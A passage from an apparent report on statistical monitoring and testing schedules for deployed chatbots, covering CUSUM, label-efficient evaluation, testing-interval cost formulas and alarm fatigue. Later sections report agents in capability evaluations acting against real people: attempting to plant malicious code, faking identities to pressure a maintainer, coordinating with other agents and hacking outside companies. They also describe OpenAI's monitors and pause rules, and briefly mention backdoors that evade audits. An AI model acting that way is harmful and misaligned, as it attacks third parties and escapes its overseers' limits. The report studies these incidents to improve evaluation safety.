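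The reset also removes the betting test's permanent 5% limit. CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm on any system, as the critics say, but the evaluator can choose how long this takes on average. If *h* is set to the logarithm of a chosen number of responses, the average time to a false alarm is guaranteed to be at least that number of responses. According to *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), the delay in detecting a real change grows in proportion to *h*. Evaluators can therefore make false alarms much rarer without increasing the delay nearly as much.

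The table shows this for a company that collects 50 responses a day and wants to detect a rise from 2% to 4%. The figures come from a standard approximation and assume independent responses.

| Average time to a false alarm | Chance of a false alarm within a year | Average delay after a real rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 63% | 480 responses (10 days) |
| 5 years | 18% | 680 responses (14 days) |
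| 20 years | 5% | 850 responses (17 days) |

Even if false alarms are one year apart on average, there is a 63% chance of at least one within any given year. Making them 20 times rarer adds only a week to the delay. Which row to choose depends partly on how much work it takes to investigate an alarm. Relying on the general guarantee is slower because it is more cautious. For an average of one year between false alarms, or 18,250 responses, it requires a limit of 9.8, which leads to a delay of about 23 days instead of 10.

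Large changes show up much sooner. If a broken filter raised the failure rate to 20%, the version in the first row would trigger an alarm after about 40 responses, or less than a day.

An alarm comes after the change it detects, and Farran criticises existing monitoring methods for confusing the two dates. The usual CUSUM estimate of when the change began is the last time the sum was zero. The company can compare that date with its own records and the supplier's changelog.

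### Savings in tests of language models

Most recent work that applies betting tests to language models uses them to reduce the number of labels needed, where a label is a judgement of whether an answer is right. *CELEUS* (2026) draws questions from a large pool and uses a smaller model to predict the results on the rest. It corrects the predictions with real labels and stops when a 95% confidence interval is 5 points wide in total. The paper compares this method with a simpler betting method that samples at random.

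| Benchmark | Labels with the simpler method | Labels with CELEUS | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of short texts (SST-2) | 6,889 | 3,156 | 54% |
| Academic subjects (MMLU) | 8,144 | 3,242 | 60% |
| News topics (AG News) | 15,336 | 5,840 | 62% |

These savings are smaller than they seem, because both methods being compared are sequential. An evaluator who fixes the sample size in advance and checks the results only once needs at most about 1,540 labels for an ordinary confidence interval of the same width. CELEUS needs at least twice as many, but it lets the evaluator stop at any time, and its guarantee doesn't rely on the usual normal approximation. It also saves only on labels, since it runs the tested model on the whole pool, which has more than 68,000 questions even in the smallest case. This could suit a test that needs expert graders, but it wouldn't help a company whose main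 cost is collecting responses.

Like CELEUS, the earlier method Cer-Eval uses the results so far to choose questions and decide when to stop, but it has no betting test. A 95% interval should miss the true value at most 5% of the time. In the same paper's simulations, Cer-Eval's intervals missed it 16.1% of the time, compared with 2.1% for CELEUS.

In *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026) study a problem closer to the company's. They test whether an update has made a model better, worse or neither, within a chosen tolerance. A prompt scores +1 if only the new version answers it correctly, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 otherwise. An automated judge predicts every score, and human labels correct its mistakes. Their method, SOLD, places several bets at once and stops when the winnings support one of the three verdicts.

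They replayed SOLD on past updates whose results were already known. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, random sampling without the judge took on average 5.41 times as many labels as SOLD. Random sampling with the judge took only 1.36 times as many, so most of the reduction came from the judge rather than from how SOLD chose prompts. Hsu and Shekhar also found that random sampling often did as well as more elaborate rules on synthetic data.

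SOLD saves fewer labels when a change is close to the tolerance. In four of its comparisons on question-answering systems, the true gain exceeded the tolerance by only 0.8 to 2.4 points. In those four, labelling every question that could affect the verdict took less than twice as many labels as SOLD.

A developer that tests every update also faces the problem of repeated looks, because each test is another chance for a false alarm. Zhou, Xie and Liu recommend procedures that use the e-values from successive tests to limit the expected share of false findings among all the changes reported. These procedures still allow some false alarms.

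Repeated testing can also be used to rank models. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) reports good rankings using about 7% to 22% of the full evaluation budget. Part of the reduction came from stopping each comparison once it had a clear winner, which doesn't help a company with only one chatbot to monitor.

Most of these studies measure accuracy or preference, not refusals. The closest to a safety test is an older paper, *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024), which uses a betting test to look for changes in a model's behaviour over time. It detected changes in toxicity with a few hundred samples. The test's main weakness is that it can miss narrow changes, such as a backdoor that makes a model misbehave only when a prompt contains a secret trigger.

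### When responses are not independent

Ville's inequality limits false alarms only if each bet is fair when nothing has changed. Correlated responses can make the bets unfair. Suppose the company sends every request twice, and the second answer always matches the first. Each harmful answer then multiplies the money by 4 instead of 2. The company reaches $20 whenever a test that counted each request once would have reached only √20, about $4.47, so the limit on the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 1/4.47, about 22%.

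The remedy is to count each group of related responses as one observation. If the company words a request in ten ways, *X* should be the share of the ten answers that are harmful. The betting formula works for any score between 0 and 1, so correlation within a group no longer matters. Xie warns that responses in a long conversation depend on what came before, so a whole conversation should also count as one observation.

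The order of the prompts can also cause false alarms. If the company always sends its hardest prompts last, the model will seem to get worse at the end of every run. Drawing the prompts in random order prevents this.

### When a whole run is unusual

Between-run noise is a more serious problem, because collecting more responses makes the problem worse. In the earlier example, this noise had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so an unlucky day might lower the refusal rate from 80% to 77%. If the company collected 5,000 responses that day, a bet tuned to a fall of that size would typically grow more than 100,000-fold, setting off an alarm even though the model had not drifted.

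The company can deal with this by treating each run as one observation and using replicates to measure the spread between runs. In the earlier example, single runs of 500 prompts had a standard deviation of 1.8 points. A sequential test with one score per run and the same 5% limit would need about two runs on average to detect a 4-point fall and about six to detect a 2-point fall. These figures assume that the company knows the spread well, so it still needs replicates for sequential testing.

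Another possible remedy comes from credit scoring. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) describes a monitor that takes the total number of defaults each month as given and looks only at which loans default, so a bad month for all borrowers doesn't set it off. A similar test for the chatbot would look at which requests get harmful answers and ignore how many do. Bad days wouldn't set it off, but neither would a filter that had weakened equally for every request, which is one of the faults the company most wants to catch.

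### When the baseline is wrong

The betting test assumes that the company knows its normal failure rate. If the company estimated 2% from 10 harmful answers in 500 responses, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 3.6%. If it was 3% all along, a company that bets against 2% with a sensible stake will almost certainly reach $20 eventually, even though nothing has changed. Given enough responses, any error in the baseline will cause a false alarm in a sequential test.

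The company could allow for uncertainty in its baseline by testing whether the rate of harmful answers exceeds 3.6%, the top of its interval. Its false-alarm limit would rise from 5% to 7.5%, because there is a 2.5% chance that the true baseline rate is above 3.6%. But it would have no reliable way to notice a rise from 2% to 3%. A larger baseline sample would need a smaller allowance, since 100 harmful answers in 5,000 responses would narrow the interval to between 1.6% and 2.4%.

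The company doesn't need a known rate if it compares two versions on the same prompts. As in McNemar's test, it looks only at the prompts whose results changed, and it bets on the direction of each change. In the earlier example, 30 prompts moved towards compliance and 10 towards refusal. A bet tuned to that ratio would reach $20 after about 25 changed prompts on average, which would take roughly 300 of the 500 prompts.

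But the company can't reuse the same April results for its bets in June and July. If the chatbot happened to refuse unusually often in April, every later month will look worse by comparison. The company needs fresh responses from the old version each time, which may be impossible to get once a supplier has withdrawn it.

The grader needs a baseline too. Li uses 200 "anchor" items with fixed human labels and has the current grader rescore them throughout monitoring. The anchors stay the same, so if the gap between the grader's scores and the human labels changes, the grader must have changed. When Li replaced one Gemini model with another as the grader, the test detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on the other.

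The anchors have to detect a change in the grader before the main monitor raises an alarm. With only 50 anchors, scored a quarter as often, Li's system wrongly attributed a simulated change in the grader to the chatbot in 48 of 60 runs on one dataset and 58 of 60 on the other, because the main alarm went off first. Li also treats the anchor baseline as exact, since the original grader scored every item before monitoring began. This holds only if that grader would give the same scores again, and Tamba called graders repeatedly and found that borderline verdicts can change.

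### Evidence that the guarantees hold in practice

The most useful evidence would come from running sequential tests on systems that have not changed. A developer could freeze a deployed system, including its filters and serving software, and run the tests on different days and at different levels of server load. An outside group could do the same with an open-weight model on its own hardware, though its servers would be less busy than a commercial provider's.

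Checking the false alarm rate takes many separate tests. By the 3/*n* rule, 60 tests with no false alarms would only just show that the rate is below 5%. Li's test raised 2 false alarms in 60 streams, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 10%. Li had set the limit at 10%, so the result fits the theory but doesn't confirm it very precisely.

The data also have to include days when server conditions are poor. CELEUS and SOLD revealed the labels of existing datasets one at a time, and Hsu and Shekhar used synthetic data. These are good checks of the mathematics, but a saved dataset contains no day-to-day variation in server conditions, so the experiments don't show how often the same methods would raise false alarms on a live chatbot.

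The developer should also test whether the monitor detects real changes, because a monitor that never raises an alarm has a low false-alarm rate too. It can do this by making deliberate changes, such as weakening a filter for a test account, without telling the people who run the monitor. If alarms follow these changes about as quickly as the theory predicts, and rarely occur when the system is held fixed, the developer would have good reason to trust the next alarm.

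## How to divide a fixed testing budget over time

A sequential test lets the company look at its results as often as it likes, but the company still pays for every response. If it can afford 2,000 responses every ten weeks, it could collect them all in one day or 200 every week.

### One large run or ten small ones

Say the test has 200 prompts, and both plans use each prompt ten times in total. The large run sends every prompt ten times in a day, and the weekly runs send each prompt once. Differences between prompts then affect both plans equally. Suppose also that responses to the same prompt vary with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, and that between-run noise has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, as in the earlier example. With *R* runs, the standard error of the average refusal rate is

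SE = √( 30² / 2,000 + 1.5² / *R* )

| Plan | Standard error | Standard error without between-run noise |
|---|---|---|
| One run of 2,000 | 1.64 points | 0.67 points |
| Five runs of 400 | 0.95 points | 0.67 points |
| Ten runs of 200 | 0.82 points | 0.67 points |

Ten small runs have half the standard error of one large run with the same total number of responses. Between-run noise makes up 83% of the variance in the large run, so even a large run of 20,000 responses would only reduce the standard error to 1.51 points. Without between-run noise, the two plans would be equally precise.

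Small runs lose some of this advantage if each run has a fixed cost, such as an engineer's time to set it up. For a given budget, the most precise plan collects

responses per run = √( (*W* / *B*) × (fixed cost of a run / cost of a response) )

where *W* and *B* are the within-run and between-run variances from the earlier formula. Here *W*/*B* is 900/2.25, or 400. If setting up a run costs as much as 100 responses, the best size is 200 responses. If it costs as much as 10,000 responses, the best size is 2,000.

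A monitor also needs to detect changes quickly, and a precise ten-week average can hide a recent one. If the chatbot weakened in week nine, most of the ten runs would predate the change and dilute its effect on the average. If the company instead pools its weekly runs with CUSUM, it will detect a 4-point fall after a little over three weeks on average. One large run every ten weeks would take nearly eight weeks, at the same rate of false alarms. Even without between-run noise, small weekly runs are faster, taking about two weeks instead of five.

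A large test makes more sense when the company needs an answer by a certain date, for instance before it releases an update. Even then, the company can spread the 2,000 responses over the days it has.

### A formula for the interval

Testing more often costs more and raises more false alarms, while testing less often leaves a weakened system in use for longer. The best interval between tests, *T*, depends on six quantities:

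- *c*, the cost of one test
- *α*, the false-alarm rate of one test
- *a*, the cost of investigating a false alarm
- *λ*, the rate of real changes
- *h*, the harm a change does per day until a test detects it
- *π*, the power of one test

Tests cost *c*/*T* per day. If changes are rare, nearly every test examines an unchanged system, so false alarms cost *αa*/*T* per day.

The cost of late detection takes two steps. A change can begin at any moment between two tests, so the next test comes *T*/2 later on average. Each test detects the change with probability *π*, so the company needs 1/*π* tests on average, and every test after the first adds another *T*. The average delay is therefore *T*/2 + (1/*π* − 1)*T*, or *T*(1/*π* − 1/2). Multiplying by the rate of changes and the daily harm gives the total:

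cost per day = (*c* + *αa*) / *T* + *λhT*(1/*π* − 1/2)

The total is lowest when the cost of testing equals the cost of late detection, which happens at

*T* = √( (*c* + *αa*) / ( *λh*(1/*π* − 1/2) ) )

In a hypothetical example, each test costs $5,000 and has a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power. A false alarm costs $20,000 to investigate. The system changes for the worse twice a year, and each change does $1,000 of harm a day until it is detected. The best interval between tests is then about 38 days. Changes go undetected for about 29 days on average, and the total cost is about $115,000 a year, split evenly between harm and the combined cost of testing and false alarms.

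The next table changes one input at a time.

| Input | New value | Best interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 38 days |
| Cost of a test | $500 | 19 days |
| Cost of a test | $50,000 | 111 days |
| Cost of a false alarm | $100,000 | 49 days |
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 36 days |
| Real changes | 8 a year | 19 days |
| Harm | $10,000 a day | 12 days |
| Power | 40% | 23 days |
| Power | 100% | 47 days |

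Because of the square root, a fourfold error in the harm or the rate of changes only doubles or halves the interval, which raises the total cost 25% above its minimum. In the example, testing monthly costs 3% more than testing every 38 days, testing quarterly costs 40% more, and testing weekly costs nearly three times as much. Cox (2013), in *An Approximate Approach to the Economic Design of x̅ Charts*, also points out that going well past the best interval raises the cost only a little.

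The formula can also compare tests of different sizes. At the best interval, the total cost depends on the choice of test only through (*c* + *αa*)(1/*π* − 1/2), and the lower this product, the better. The company can therefore choose a test without knowing how often its system changes or how much harm a change does. Again with invented figures:

| Test | Best interval | Product |
|---|---|---|
| $3,000, 60% power | 25 days | 4,667 |
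| $5,000, 80% power | 38 days | 4,500 |
| $8,000, 95% power | 55 days | 4,974 |

The total cost varies with the square root of the product, so the most expensive plan costs only about 5% more than the cheapest. Over this range, it hardly matters whether the company runs larger tests less often or smaller tests more often, as long as the interval suits the test.

### Factories and standby equipment

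Manufacturers worked on this problem long before AI developers did. A control chart plots measurements of samples from a production line and signals a fault when a measurement falls outside set limits. In 1956, the statistician Acheson J. Duncan showed how to choose the sample size, the interval between samples and the limits to nearly maximize the income from the process. *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) calls this the first cost model for a control chart and credits Lorenzen and Vance with a unified version in 1986. Neither Duncan's model nor the company's formula includes the cost of repairs.

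Cox uses a model of this type with the same average delay, *T*(1/*π* − 1/2), plus a correction for changes that are not rare. In the company's example, the correction would add less than a day. Cox also counts the time spent measuring the samples and investigating the alarm. That time adds to the harm but doesn't depend on the interval, so it barely affects the choice of *T*.

Maintenance engineers developed a similar theory for machines that fail silently, such as an idle backup generator. *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* weighs the cost of each check against the loss for each unit of time a failure goes undetected. If checks are evenly spaced and always detect a failure, it goes unnoticed for half an interval on average, which matches the company's formula at 100% power. Kaio and Osaki (1988) consider a policy by Barlow and colleagues the best known in this field.

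These theories have had less influence on practice than their age would suggest. Ho (2023), in *Shewhart control chart*, tells students that people usually choose the sampling interval arbitrarily. Factories also have better data than AI evaluators, since they can count past faults and estimate the cost of a defective part. A company with a chatbot has to guess most of the formula's inputs, so the formula is more useful for showing which guesses matter than for setting an exact date.

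### Assumptions that can fail

The formula assumes that the interval is short compared with the time between changes. In *An approximate optimal economic inspection interval*, Deeb and Hryniewicz (2004) derived a formula for production runs of limited length. It reduces to the company's formula when runs are long and repairs bring large gains. Compared with exact solutions, their approximation was about 7% too short when the best interval was about a fifth of the average time between changes, as in the company's example, and 16% too short when it was about half. The 7% error hardly affected the expected loss.

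It also assumes that tests are independent, so a change missed once has the same chance of detection next time. This is why the best interval is shorter when power is low. The assumption fails for a jailbreak that the test's prompts don't cover, because the test will miss it every time. If the test always detects four fifths of changes and never detects the rest, its average power is still 80%, but the best interval rises from 38 days to 52 because rerunning the test won't find the changes it missed. The company would do better to spend what it saves by testing less often on new prompts.

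The formula assumes a rule that judges each test on its own, with the same power every time, so it does not fit CUSUM, which pools new results with evidence from earlier tests. *Economic Design of Memory-Type Control Charts* (2017) disputes Lorenzen and Vance's cost formula for charts of this kind.

Pooling also changes the best interval when tests are nearly free. With *c* = 0, the company's formula still gives an interval of about 16 days, because it judges each test separately and each extra test can raise a false alarm. In *The Bayesian process control with multiple assignable causes* (2012), which updates its estimate of the process after every sample, the best interval shrinks towards zero when sampling is free, because more data can't hurt when all the evidence is weighed together.

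Harm can end before a test finds the fault, and *Inspection Procedures when Failure Symptoms Are Delayed* deals with failures that eventually reveal themselves. If users of the chatbot reported every fault within ten days on average, the company would lose about $55 a day without any tests. Its tests and false alarms cost $157 a day in the example, so it should not run them at that price. This may hold for a chatbot that becomes rude, but not for a weakened filter that attackers keep quiet about.

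The rate of changes is also uncertain, and it varies over time. At the 0.86 changes a year that Chauvin and colleagues measured across endpoints, the best interval would be 58 days, though many of those changes may not have affected safety. *Determining the most appropriate sampling interval for a Shewhart X-chart* (1986) proposes changing the interval whenever the rate of disturbances shifts. The company could, for example, test more often in months when its supplier is replacing servers. If the company has no idea of the rate, it could plan for the worst case, as *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* does for equipment.

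### Catastrophic harm

The formula uses average harm, so it treats a steady loss the same as a small chance of disaster. A fault that causes $1,000 of complaints a day has the same *h* as one that carries a one-in-ten-million daily chance of a $10 billion loss, so the formula gives 38 days for both. But nobody can estimate a one-in-ten-million chance with any confidence. If the true chance is 100 times higher, the best interval is under four days.

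A company may also test too rarely if other people bear most of the harm. If nine tenths of the harm falls on people outside the company, and the company counts only its own share, its *h* is a tenth of the true figure. It would then choose an interval of about 121 days, when 38 would be best for everyone together. A disaster could also bankrupt the company, which would limit its own losses but not other people's.

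For such cases, engineers sometimes set a limit on risk instead of minimising cost. Nakagawa (1980) schedules checks of a standby generator often enough to cap the probability that it has already failed when someone needs it. A report for the US Federal Railroad Administration sets the inspection interval so that, at a chosen level of confidence, no more than a given percentage of units in service have failed.

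The same approach would be expensive for the company in the example, whose chatbot is in a weakened state about 14% of the time. To reduce this to 1%, the company would have to test every two and a half days, at a cost of about $890,000 a year in tests and false alarms. A more powerful or cheaper test would lower the cost, as would fewer changes to the system.

If neither is possible, it may be best not to run the system at all. In *The Bayesian process control with multiple assignable causes*, this is optimal when samples are so infrequent that an undetected fault would cost too much. A company that can't afford to test a dangerous system often enough is in much the same position.

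### What different tests cost

A single evaluation can cost anywhere from a few dollars to thousands of dollars. At the prices used earlier, the company's 500-request refusal test costs about $2 before grading. Agent tests use far more tokens. Bjarnason and colleagues used 25.58 billion tokens in their 60,000 attempts at software problems, or about 426,000 per attempt. At that rate, one run of 500 problems takes about 213 million tokens, roughly a thousand times as many as the refusal test. At the same average price per token, that run would cost about $2,100, and the nine runs needed to detect a 2-point difference would cost about $19,000. The actual cost depends heavily on what the provider charges for text that the agent rereads at each step.

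Expert studies cost more because they take up people's time. If ten biologists each spend two weeks on a study, at an invented rate of $100 an hour, their time alone costs $80,000. The table below uses these costs in the formula and keeps the other invented figures the same, including 80% power for every test.

| Test | Cost | Best interval |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal test, 500 requests | $2 | 16 days |
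| Agent test, one run | $2,100 | 28 days |
| Agent test, nine runs | $19,000 | 70 days |
| Expert study | $80,000 | 140 days |

The expert study costs 40,000 times as much as the refusal test, but the best interval between runs is only nine times as long. False alarms add an average of $1,000 to the cost of each refusal test, so making the test itself cheaper would barely change how often to run it. Fewer false alarms, or a cheaper way to investigate them, would let the company run it much more often.

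The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out how much harm a testing schedule assumes. A company that runs the $80,000 study every six months is acting as if an undetected change did about $600 of harm a day. That figure may be reasonable for a chatbot that recommends recipes, but it is hard to defend for one that could help someone make a biological weapon.

Human grading can make a cheap test expensive, and it is hard to budget for. Zhou, Xie and Liu point out that a budget of labels fixed in advance can run out before the evidence is conclusive, or waste labels when the answer is already clear. The company could instead set a yearly grading budget and let each test draw on it as needed. Automated judges can reduce the cost, but the saving is limited when human labels are used to correct their predictions. Zhou, Xie and Liu cite a result by Dorner and colleagues that, with a budget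 fixed in advance, this method saves at most half of the labels if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades.

### When the test itself is dangerous

Some evaluations can also harm people outside the laboratory. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models to compare two simulated networks. It gave the agents internet access and, as is usual in capability evaluations, switched off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

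AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the alert and paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On 1 October 2026, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* that it could resume most of its evaluation work. By then it had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed how it designs its tests.

A hazard like this should be included in *c*, because each additional run could cause an incident. If each test in the company's example had a 1% chance of causing $1 million of damage, the average cost per test would rise by $10,000 and the best interval between tests would increase from 38 days to 62. The chance of an incident also depends on the model. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, while the other five models took none in 44. The most capable models may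 therefore be the most dangerous to test, although an undetected problem in them could also do the most harm.

Evaluators can also reduce the hazard by improving their controls instead of testing less often. AISI attributes the behaviour partly to its own set-up. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules, and nobody had told the agents not to act against real people. AISI's security team noticed the problem through general network monitoring, because no system monitored the evaluation as it ran. Better controls cost money, but if they prevent enough incidents, they lower *c* overall and make frequent testing affordable again. They may not remove the hazard, since some agents broke the rules even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly.

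The runs in the incident were also not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Anyone who repeats an agent test to measure noise therefore has to keep each run from leaving anything behind for the next.

Other organisations had similar trouble that summer. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79* that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into outside companies from supposedly secure internal environments. Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks*. OpenAI slowed the training of some models for two weeks while it improved its security, according to Greenberg's *OpenAI Pauses AI Training Following Security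 Breaches*. Pausing tests has its own drawback, because nobody can measure the dangerous ability until testing resumes.

These hazards are a reason to run dangerous capability evaluations rarely and thoroughly, and to rely on refusal tests for frequent checks. A refusal test only asks the chatbot to write text, so it can't attack anyone's network, but it still requires access to the system. Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps* summarises a study by RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, which found no common framework for granting outside evaluators access to unreleased models or for revoking it. An evaluator who tests such a model every week needs constant access, but if the tests happen twice a year, the developer can withdraw access between them.

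## What frequent alarms do to the people who answer them

The formula for the best interval counts every false alarm as the same fixed loss and assumes that someone investigates every alarm properly. But people who have answered many false alarms may stop answering them. Suppose the engineers at the company with the chatbot act on only half of their alarms. A test with 80% power then leads to action on 40% of real changes, and using 40% as the power in the formula shortens the best interval from 38 days to 23. But if the engineers ignore alarms because there are too many, testing more often could lead them to ignore even more.

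### Alert fatigue and the false-alarm rate

Alert fatigue is a slower or weaker response to alarms after many earlier ones were false or unimportant. Hospitals usually call it alarm fatigue. It affects the people who answer the alarms and is distinct from the false-alarm rate, which is a property of the test.

Two teams can have the same false-alarm rate per test and very different workloads. A team that runs one test a month with a 5% false-alarm rate gets a false alarm about every 20 months. A team that checks 50 independent measures every day, such as refusal rates for 50 topics, gets about 900 a year at the same rate, or one every ten hours. Investigating them all would cost about $18 million a year at the $20,000 per investigation assumed earlier, so in practice the team would start skipping some.

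Correct alarms can also cause fatigue. An engineer who spends a day investigating a real but harmless change, such as new graphics chips, may take the next alarm less seriously.

### Why daily checks produce mostly false alarms

If a system changes about 1.8 times a year, checking it daily instead of monthly adds hundreds of checks but no extra changes, so a larger share of the alarms are false. The table assumes 80% power and counts true alarms only on the first check after a change.

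| Frequency of checks | Checks that coincide with a new change | True alarms at a 5% false-alarm rate | True alarms at a 0.1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 1 in 7 | 74% | 99% |
| Weekly | 1 in 28 | 37% | 97% |
| Daily | 1 in 200 | 7% | 80% |

Of 200,000 daily checks, 1,000 would coincide with a change, and 800 of those would raise an alarm. The other 199,000 would produce 9,950 false alarms at a 5% false-alarm rate, but only 199 at 0.1%. When changes are rare, most of the alarms from a test that seems accurate can therefore be false. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research on security alarms, credits Axelsson with formalising this problem for cyberattack alarms, since real attacks are also rare.

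The 80% figure depends on keeping the power at 80%, which takes about 2.2 times as many responses. If the company tightens the limit without collecting more data, power falls to about 31%. About 61% of its alarms would then be true, but it would miss more than two thirds of real changes at the first check.

Sequential tests can make false alarms rare on each measure, but the total still grows with the number of measures. A team running 50 CUSUM charts, each averaging one false alarm every five years, would get about ten false alarms a year.

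### Alarms in intensive care

Hospitals have studied alarm fatigue for longer than AI developers have. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) covers every alarm from the bedside monitors in five intensive care units over 31 days. The monitors produced about 2.6 million alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, an average of 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

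Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 audible alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm against the recorded signals and judged 88.8% to be false. The false share ranged from 32% for ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that stops the heart from pumping, to 97% for one type of slow heartbeat.

A single patient caused 45% of the alarms checked. This patient's heartbeat gave a weak signal on six of the seven available recordings, and the software undercounted the beats even though the seventh signal was strong enough to count them. But this patient doesn't explain the overall result, because even if all of those alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too.

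Poor settings caused many other alarms. One patient's heart rate averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute, and the hospital's default alarm limit was 130. Nobody adjusted the limit, and the monitor produced an average of 211 alarms an hour, audible and silent, for six days. A refusal rate that is normally close to its alarm limit would also set off frequent alarms for the company.

Many of the true alarms did not require treatment either. The monitors correctly detected 168 episodes of ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, excluding those of one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Only 12 lasted the 30 seconds at which guidelines recommend treatment. All 12 were life-threatening, so staff who had learned to ignore this alarm would have been taking a serious risk.

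### Whether the alarms cause people to miss emergencies

Drew and colleagues counted alarms and judged their accuracy, but did not measure how nurses responded. They also describe a widely publicised death outside the study period, in which no one working on the unit recalled hearing the repeated alarms for the patient's low heart rate. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed. This case is evidence that alarm fatigue can have fatal results, but one case can't show how often it does.

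Some studies observe how people respond to alarms. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* reports that nurses responded ineffectively to 61% of alarms before a manual was introduced and 53% afterwards. An ineffective response meant silencing, ignoring or switching off an alarm without finding its cause, or responding late. The rate of ineffective responses comes closer to measuring fatigue, though nurses might also ignore alarms because they are busy with another patient. It doesn't count missed emergencies, because ignoring a false alarm usually does the patient no harm.

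Observation is expensive, which may be one reason there are few such studies. *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* cites a cost of more than $300 per hour of video recorded and analysed. Its researchers saved money by using cheap computers that took a picture every five seconds.

Surveys cost less, but they measure how tired of alarms people say they are. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* used a questionnaire with 70 nurses at a German hospital and found no significant difference in alarm fatigue between those who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. This is weak evidence that exposure doesn't matter, because a sample of that size could detect only a fairly large difference.

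*Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* states that researchers have not established how strongly the number of alarms affects fatigue or agreed on how to measure fatigue. The evidence that most alarms in intensive care are false is therefore much better than the evidence on how many emergencies staff miss as a result. But the time alarms take up is a burden even if nobody misses anything. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* reports that alarms take up 35% of an intensive care nurse's working time.

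### What security teams can measure

A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's computers for attacks. Its work is more like monitoring a chatbot than nursing is, because analysts investigate logs and may have hours to decide.

Papers in this field, including *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026), cite Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic's 2022 study, which has "99% false positives" in its title. It is a qualitative study of analysts' views, so the 99% is not a count of the alarms at a typical centre.

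The survey of security research suggests a more useful measure, the uninvestigated rate, which is the share of all alarms on which an analyst never makes a decision. The survey's false-positive rate is the share of harmless alarms that an analyst labels malicious. It measures the analyst's errors, so it can't stand in for a test's false-alarm rate.

The company could easily calculate its uninvestigated rate from its own records. A rising rate would be an early sign of overload, but it would not show how many of the ignored alarms were real. To find that out, the company could use the deliberate, unannounced changes described earlier for testing its monitor, and record both whether the alarm goes off and whether an engineer acts on it.

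### How OpenAI handles alarms

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI described a new system for monitoring models during training and testing. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. These investigators work in stages, each using more computing than the last, and examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events.

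OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

A rule that pauses training when an alarm goes unresolved partly protects against alert fatigue, because an alarm that staff ignore should still stop the run. It also makes false alarms more disruptive, since a legitimate training run may stop while staff look for proof that nothing is wrong. A tired team could still defeat the rule by declaring alarms false too readily.

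People spend most of the response time deciding what to do. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report from November, describes a mechanism that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. According to the report, OpenAI also halts work automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet. An automatic stop avoids the wait for a decision, but it suits only signals that are rarely wrong or too dangerous to leave for half an hour.

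OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models, though this varies widely between tasks. Monitoring also takes staff time. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported in November that monitoring now covered most internal and external uses, so the number of alarms may have grown since August.

False alarms also cause problems for customers. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, says that a related system can stop a customer's agent in the middle of a task. The guide warns that the system may flag legitimate activity, and that there is no general way to resume a stopped conversation. Some alerts also give no reason, so customers have to work out what happened from their own records.

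Neither the August post nor the guide gives a false-alarm rate or the number of alarms staff receive. Outsiders can't tell from them whether the teams get one page a month or ten a night, and how well a 30-minute limit is likely to work depends heavily on that number.

Live monitoring also differs from rerunning a test set, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats them as separate methods. Monitoring is meant to catch single dangerous actions, which the team may have to stop at once. A rerun measures a shift across many responses, so the company can often spend a day checking a four-point fall before it acts.

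### Grouped alarms and severity levels

Grouping combines related alarms into one message. It works best when many measures shift for the same reason. If a faulty update shifts 30 refusal rates at once, the engineers need only one alarm.

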